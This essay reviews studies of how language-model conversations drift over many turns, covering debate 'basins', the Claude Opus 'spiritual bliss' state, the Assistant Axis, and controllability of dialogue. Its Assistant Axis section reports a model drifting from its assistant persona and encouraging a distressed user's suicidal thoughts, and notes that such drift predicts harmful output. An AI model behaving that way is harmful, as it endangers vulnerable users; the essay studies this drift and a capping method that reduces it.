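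They treat the region where a model's self-play debates end as its basin. The basin separation score for model A is

S(A) = (average squared distance from A's endpoints to those of the nearest other model) / (average squared distance from A's endpoints to their own centre)

The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 as evidence that a model's basin is separate from its neighbours, but the formula can't produce a score below 1. Let W(A) and W(B) be the spreads of two models' endpoints around their own centres, and let D be the distance between the centres. The numerator then equals W(A) + W(B) + D², so

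S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + D²)/W(A)

Two models with identical clouds of endpoints would each score 2. A score below 2 means that the neighbour's endpoints are, on average, closer to A's centre than A's own endpoints are. This was true of four of the eight models:

| Model | Basin separation | Final spread across topics, relative to turn 1 | Pull toward partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
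| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus (10 turns) | 1.84 | 2.59 | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 | 0.52 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.51 | 0.59 |

The models differ in where they end up. Selected debates ended in similar regions when they were repeated with three random seeds, and also when neutral roles replaced the opposing ones. In a separate test, endpoints grouped weakly but reliably by model and did not group by topic. But the regions overlap, and for five of the eight models, endpoints on different topics were further apart at the end than at turn 1, whereas a strong attractor would bring them closer together. Ko and Geiping acknowledge that the endpoints do not collapse to a point and describe them as broad, "attractor-like" basins.

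The last column gives the pull, which is the share of the distance a model moved from its own self-play endpoint toward its partner's. Suppose A ends at 0 and B at 10 when each debates itself, and they end at 2 and 6 when they debate each other. A has moved 20% of the way toward B and B has moved 40% of the way toward A, so A influenced B more. In the real debates, Claude Haiku moved least and GPT-4.1 nano moved most. On average, the two models' endpoints were 23.6% closer than in self-play, but results ranged from 68% closer for one pair to slightly farther apart for another.

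Some pull toward the partner would appear even if partners had no influence. If a model's self-play debate happened to end unusually far from its partner's region, a second self-play debate would probably end closer. Ko and Geiping estimated a baseline for movement in other directions by substituting endpoints from other topics, and found that ordinary variation accounted for most of it (0.75 out of 0.82). The pull also needs a baseline, which they could estimate by repeating the self-play debates.

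The evidence from the text is more convincing. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation instead of the topic, and its partners started doing this more than they did in self-play. They also copied its use of bold type and its attempts to end the conversation. So models influence one another's style, as Vaid's agents influenced one another's cheating.

### The "spiritual bliss" state

The best-known candidate for an attractor in conversation comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Researchers ran 200 conversations in which two copies of the model talked freely for 30 turns. The conversations consistently moved toward consciousness and then toward spiritual themes, with expressions of gratitude and, in some cases, little except emojis and single words. Nobody had trained the model to do this. A few extreme conversations can make the averages misleading. The spiral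 emoji appeared 15 times per conversation on average, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about nine tenths of the total.

Ko and Geiping mention one possible explanation, which is that each copy returns a slightly intensified version of what it received. If every message were 10% more effusive than the last, effusiveness would grow by a factor of about 17 over 30 messages. This would explain why the conversation moves away from ordinary talk, but it would not by itself make different conversations end in the same place, because the same tendency would also have to dominate from many starting points.

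The best evidence that the blissful state is an attractor comes from a different set of tests, in which an auditor gave the model specific tasks, some of them harmful. About 13% of these conversations reached the state within 50 turns. One began with plans for a criminal network and ended with Buddhist phrases. Anthropic observed no other comparable state. But if the state is an attractor, most of these conversations either started from points that don't lead to it or needed more than 50 turns to reach it.

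The state also depends on whether the experiment lets the model end the conversation. When the model could end conversations with itself, it did so at turn 7 on average. Two copies that can't leave must keep writing after they run out of things to discuss, so an explanation of where they end up has to include the set-up as well as the model.

### The Assistant Axis

The studies so far describe only text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) connect a similar kind of drift to a variable inside the network. They asked three open models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester. For each role, they combined five prompts with 240 questions, kept the answers in which the model played the role, and averaged the activations. The Assistant Axis is the direction they got by subtracting the average of all the roles from the average for the model's ordinary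 behaviour.

In each model, the axis was close to the direction along which the roles varied most. The roles fell in nearly the same order along that direction in all three models (correlations above 0.92), with reviewers and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other.

Researchers can measure a model's position on the axis at every turn of a conversation. Lu and colleagues found that coding and practical questions kept the models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures and questions about the model's nature moved them away, and this movement predicted harmful or bizarre behaviour. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted steadily away from the assistant end while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

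To test whether position along the axis has a causal effect, they used activation capping, which changes activations only when their position leaves a normal range. For example, if the lower limit is 2, capping moves an activation at −1 up by 3 units along the axis and leaves one at 4 unchanged. Capping reduced harmful responses without degrading the models' abilities, and it mitigated the harm in the conversation with the distressed user. This kind of drift may therefore depend on just one number per turn.

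Steering a model far from the assistant end often produced a mystical, theatrical style. This resembles the blissful conversations, many of which also began with questions about a model's own nature. But Lu and colleagues did not study Claude, so the connection is a guess.

Lu and colleagues conclude that training only "loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona. The drift they describe could come from the model's own dynamics or from a user who keeps pushing. To tell these apart, researchers could let a model drift, then return to coding questions and track its position on the assistant axis. Recovery within a turn or two would mean that the position depends mostly on the current message, while slow or no recovery would mean that the earlier conversation still affects it. The axis could also help with Lampinen and colleagues' factuality probe. The probe's readings seemed to depend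 on the role the model was playing, and the axis could measure how far that role was from the ordinary assistant.

### Are these attractors?

Attractors are states that draw in nearby states and keep them, so whether these runs have attractors depends first on what the state is. In the paraphrase loops, the model receives only the latest text, so that text is the state, and the next text depends only on it and the random choice of words. In a debate or a conversation, the state is the whole history, which keeps growing, so at most some summary of it can settle.

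An embedding of the latest message may be too crude a summary of a conversation to predict how it continues. If a debater conceded a point at turn 5 in one debate but not in another, the two debates could later reach messages with the same embedding and still continue differently. Tacheny agrees that embeddings are not the true state and uses them only to observe it. Ko and Geiping say that they use "attractor" by analogy. These replies are reasonable, but both studies still only describe where runs have been, and a forecast needs a state that at least roughly determines where they go next.

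The runs are also short. Tacheny defines convergence only over the steps observed and claims nothing about the limit. For the sentences about music, a run that ended at step 13 would have suggested a stable cycle of wording, but the cycle had faded by step 50. Wang and colleagues stopped at round 15, so they could have missed a similar late change.

Few studies disturb a run to see whether it returns to its earlier pattern. Wang and colleagues came closest, by editing 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. The cycle therefore withstands steady interference, especially when the edits preserve sentence structure. But because the edits never stopped, the experiment doesn't show whether a loop would return to the same two texts after a single disturbance, settle into two new ones, or keep changing.

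I think "attractor" is a fair word for the paraphrase cycles over the rounds tested, but "tendency" would be more accurate for the debates. The blissful state is somewhere between the two, because conversations reached it from very different starting points but nobody has shown what happens when something interrupts it.

### Controlling a conversation

Engineers often need to know less than where a system will end up by itself. They ask which outcomes they can bring about. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, apply this question to dialogue. Their equation for the next reply includes every earlier reply and every earlier input, so it avoids the problem of treating the latest message as the state:

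x(t) = φ(x(t−1), …, x(0); u(t−1), …, u(0))

Here x is a text, u is the user's input, and φ is the model. An outcome is reachable from a starting text if some sequence of inputs produces it. It is controllable if it is reachable from all starting texts, or in practice from at least 90% of them.

We can't try every input, so we sample inputs at random. Suppose the outcome is a formality score from 0 to 1, divided into N = 10 bins, and we want to find every bin that random inputs hit with a probability of at least p = 0.05. The chance of missing a particular one of these bins in m attempts is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance of missing at least one of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. With 104 attempts, this bound is just under 5%, and we can calculate it without knowing anything about the network.

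Cheng and colleagues then asked three small models for stories of a given formality. After each story, the user said whether it was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and actual scores. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Feedback also made the models overshoot, so a story that was too formal was often followed by one too informal.

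A model can count as fully controllable without producing the score a user requests. If a request for 0.3 produces a story at 0.8, then 0.8 counts as reachable. In a separate test without examples, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, while random stories would have missed by 0.33. The guarantees apply to new starting texts of the same kind as those sampled, but not to other kinds of text, other prompts or other tasks.

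A different approach is to add a state variable whose dynamics are known. Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model an external mood, which ordinary code updated at each turn and inserted into the prompt. Let a be the mood, v its velocity and â the mood estimated from the latest exchange. Then

v(t+1) = μ v(t) + (1 − μ)(â(t) − a(t))

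a(t+1) = a(t) + v(t+1)

The constant μ sets the inertia. The scripted conversation had 25 turns, with hostile messages from turn 6 and friendly ones from turn 14. Subaharan counted a recovery when the mood became positive again after its lowest point. With μ = 0 and μ = 0.8, the mood recovered in all five runs, at turn 14. With μ = 0.95, it never recovered. The version without a stored mood never recovered either, and its readings stayed near zero throughout.

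Much of this follows from the equations, without the language model. If â stays constant, disturbances shrink by a factor of √μ per turn while the mood oscillates. The memory length is therefore about 9 turns for μ = 0.8 and 39 turns for μ = 0.95, which is longer than the conversation. With μ = 0, the mood equals the latest estimate, so its recovery at turn 14 reflects the script.

The experiment shows that an engineer can build a variable with predictable long-run behaviour into an agent loop. But the recoveries it found were in that variable. Subaharan found in a separate test that different moods changed the model's tone, but a positive mood at turn 14 doesn't guarantee that the model's replies had become friendlier.

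### Pushing a run and forecasting a new one

To test the debates properly, researchers could stop one after turn 15 and make two versions, one unchanged and one with a single message replaced by something typical of another model. They would continue each version many times, since two continuations of the same debate also differ by chance. If the average gap between the versions shrank over the next turns, say from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, the debate would be returning to its earlier course. If the gap persisted, researchers could make a third version and delete the replacement message from its history after a few turns. If the debate recovered only after the deletion, that would mean the replacement text, rather than the model's own tendencies, had been keeping it off course.

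Forecasts would need equally careful comparisons. Ko and Geiping could locate the basins using 15 topics and predict the endpoints for the other five, or use debates between some pairs of models to predict the outcomes for new pairs. The forecast should beat two simple rules: that the debate will end where it is after a few turns, and that a model will finish in the style of its first reply. If it doesn't, the "basin" may be just a writing style that was visible from the start.

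The existing data can't rule this out. Ko and Geiping point out that the debates begin in a shared region and separate later. But the spread across topics at turn 1 is identical to four decimal places for six of the eight models, which suggests that turn 1 is the scripted opening. If so, the models would separate as soon as they wrote anything of their own. Still, agreement rises and rebuttals become rarer over the course of the debates, so there is some change to forecast.

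Predicting the behaviour of a new model is harder, because finding its basin by self-play requires running the same conversations we want to predict. The Assistant Axis is more promising, because the main direction of variation among roles was very similar in three models from different companies. Researchers could use those three models to list the conversations that cause the most drift, then test the list on a current model that none of these studies included.
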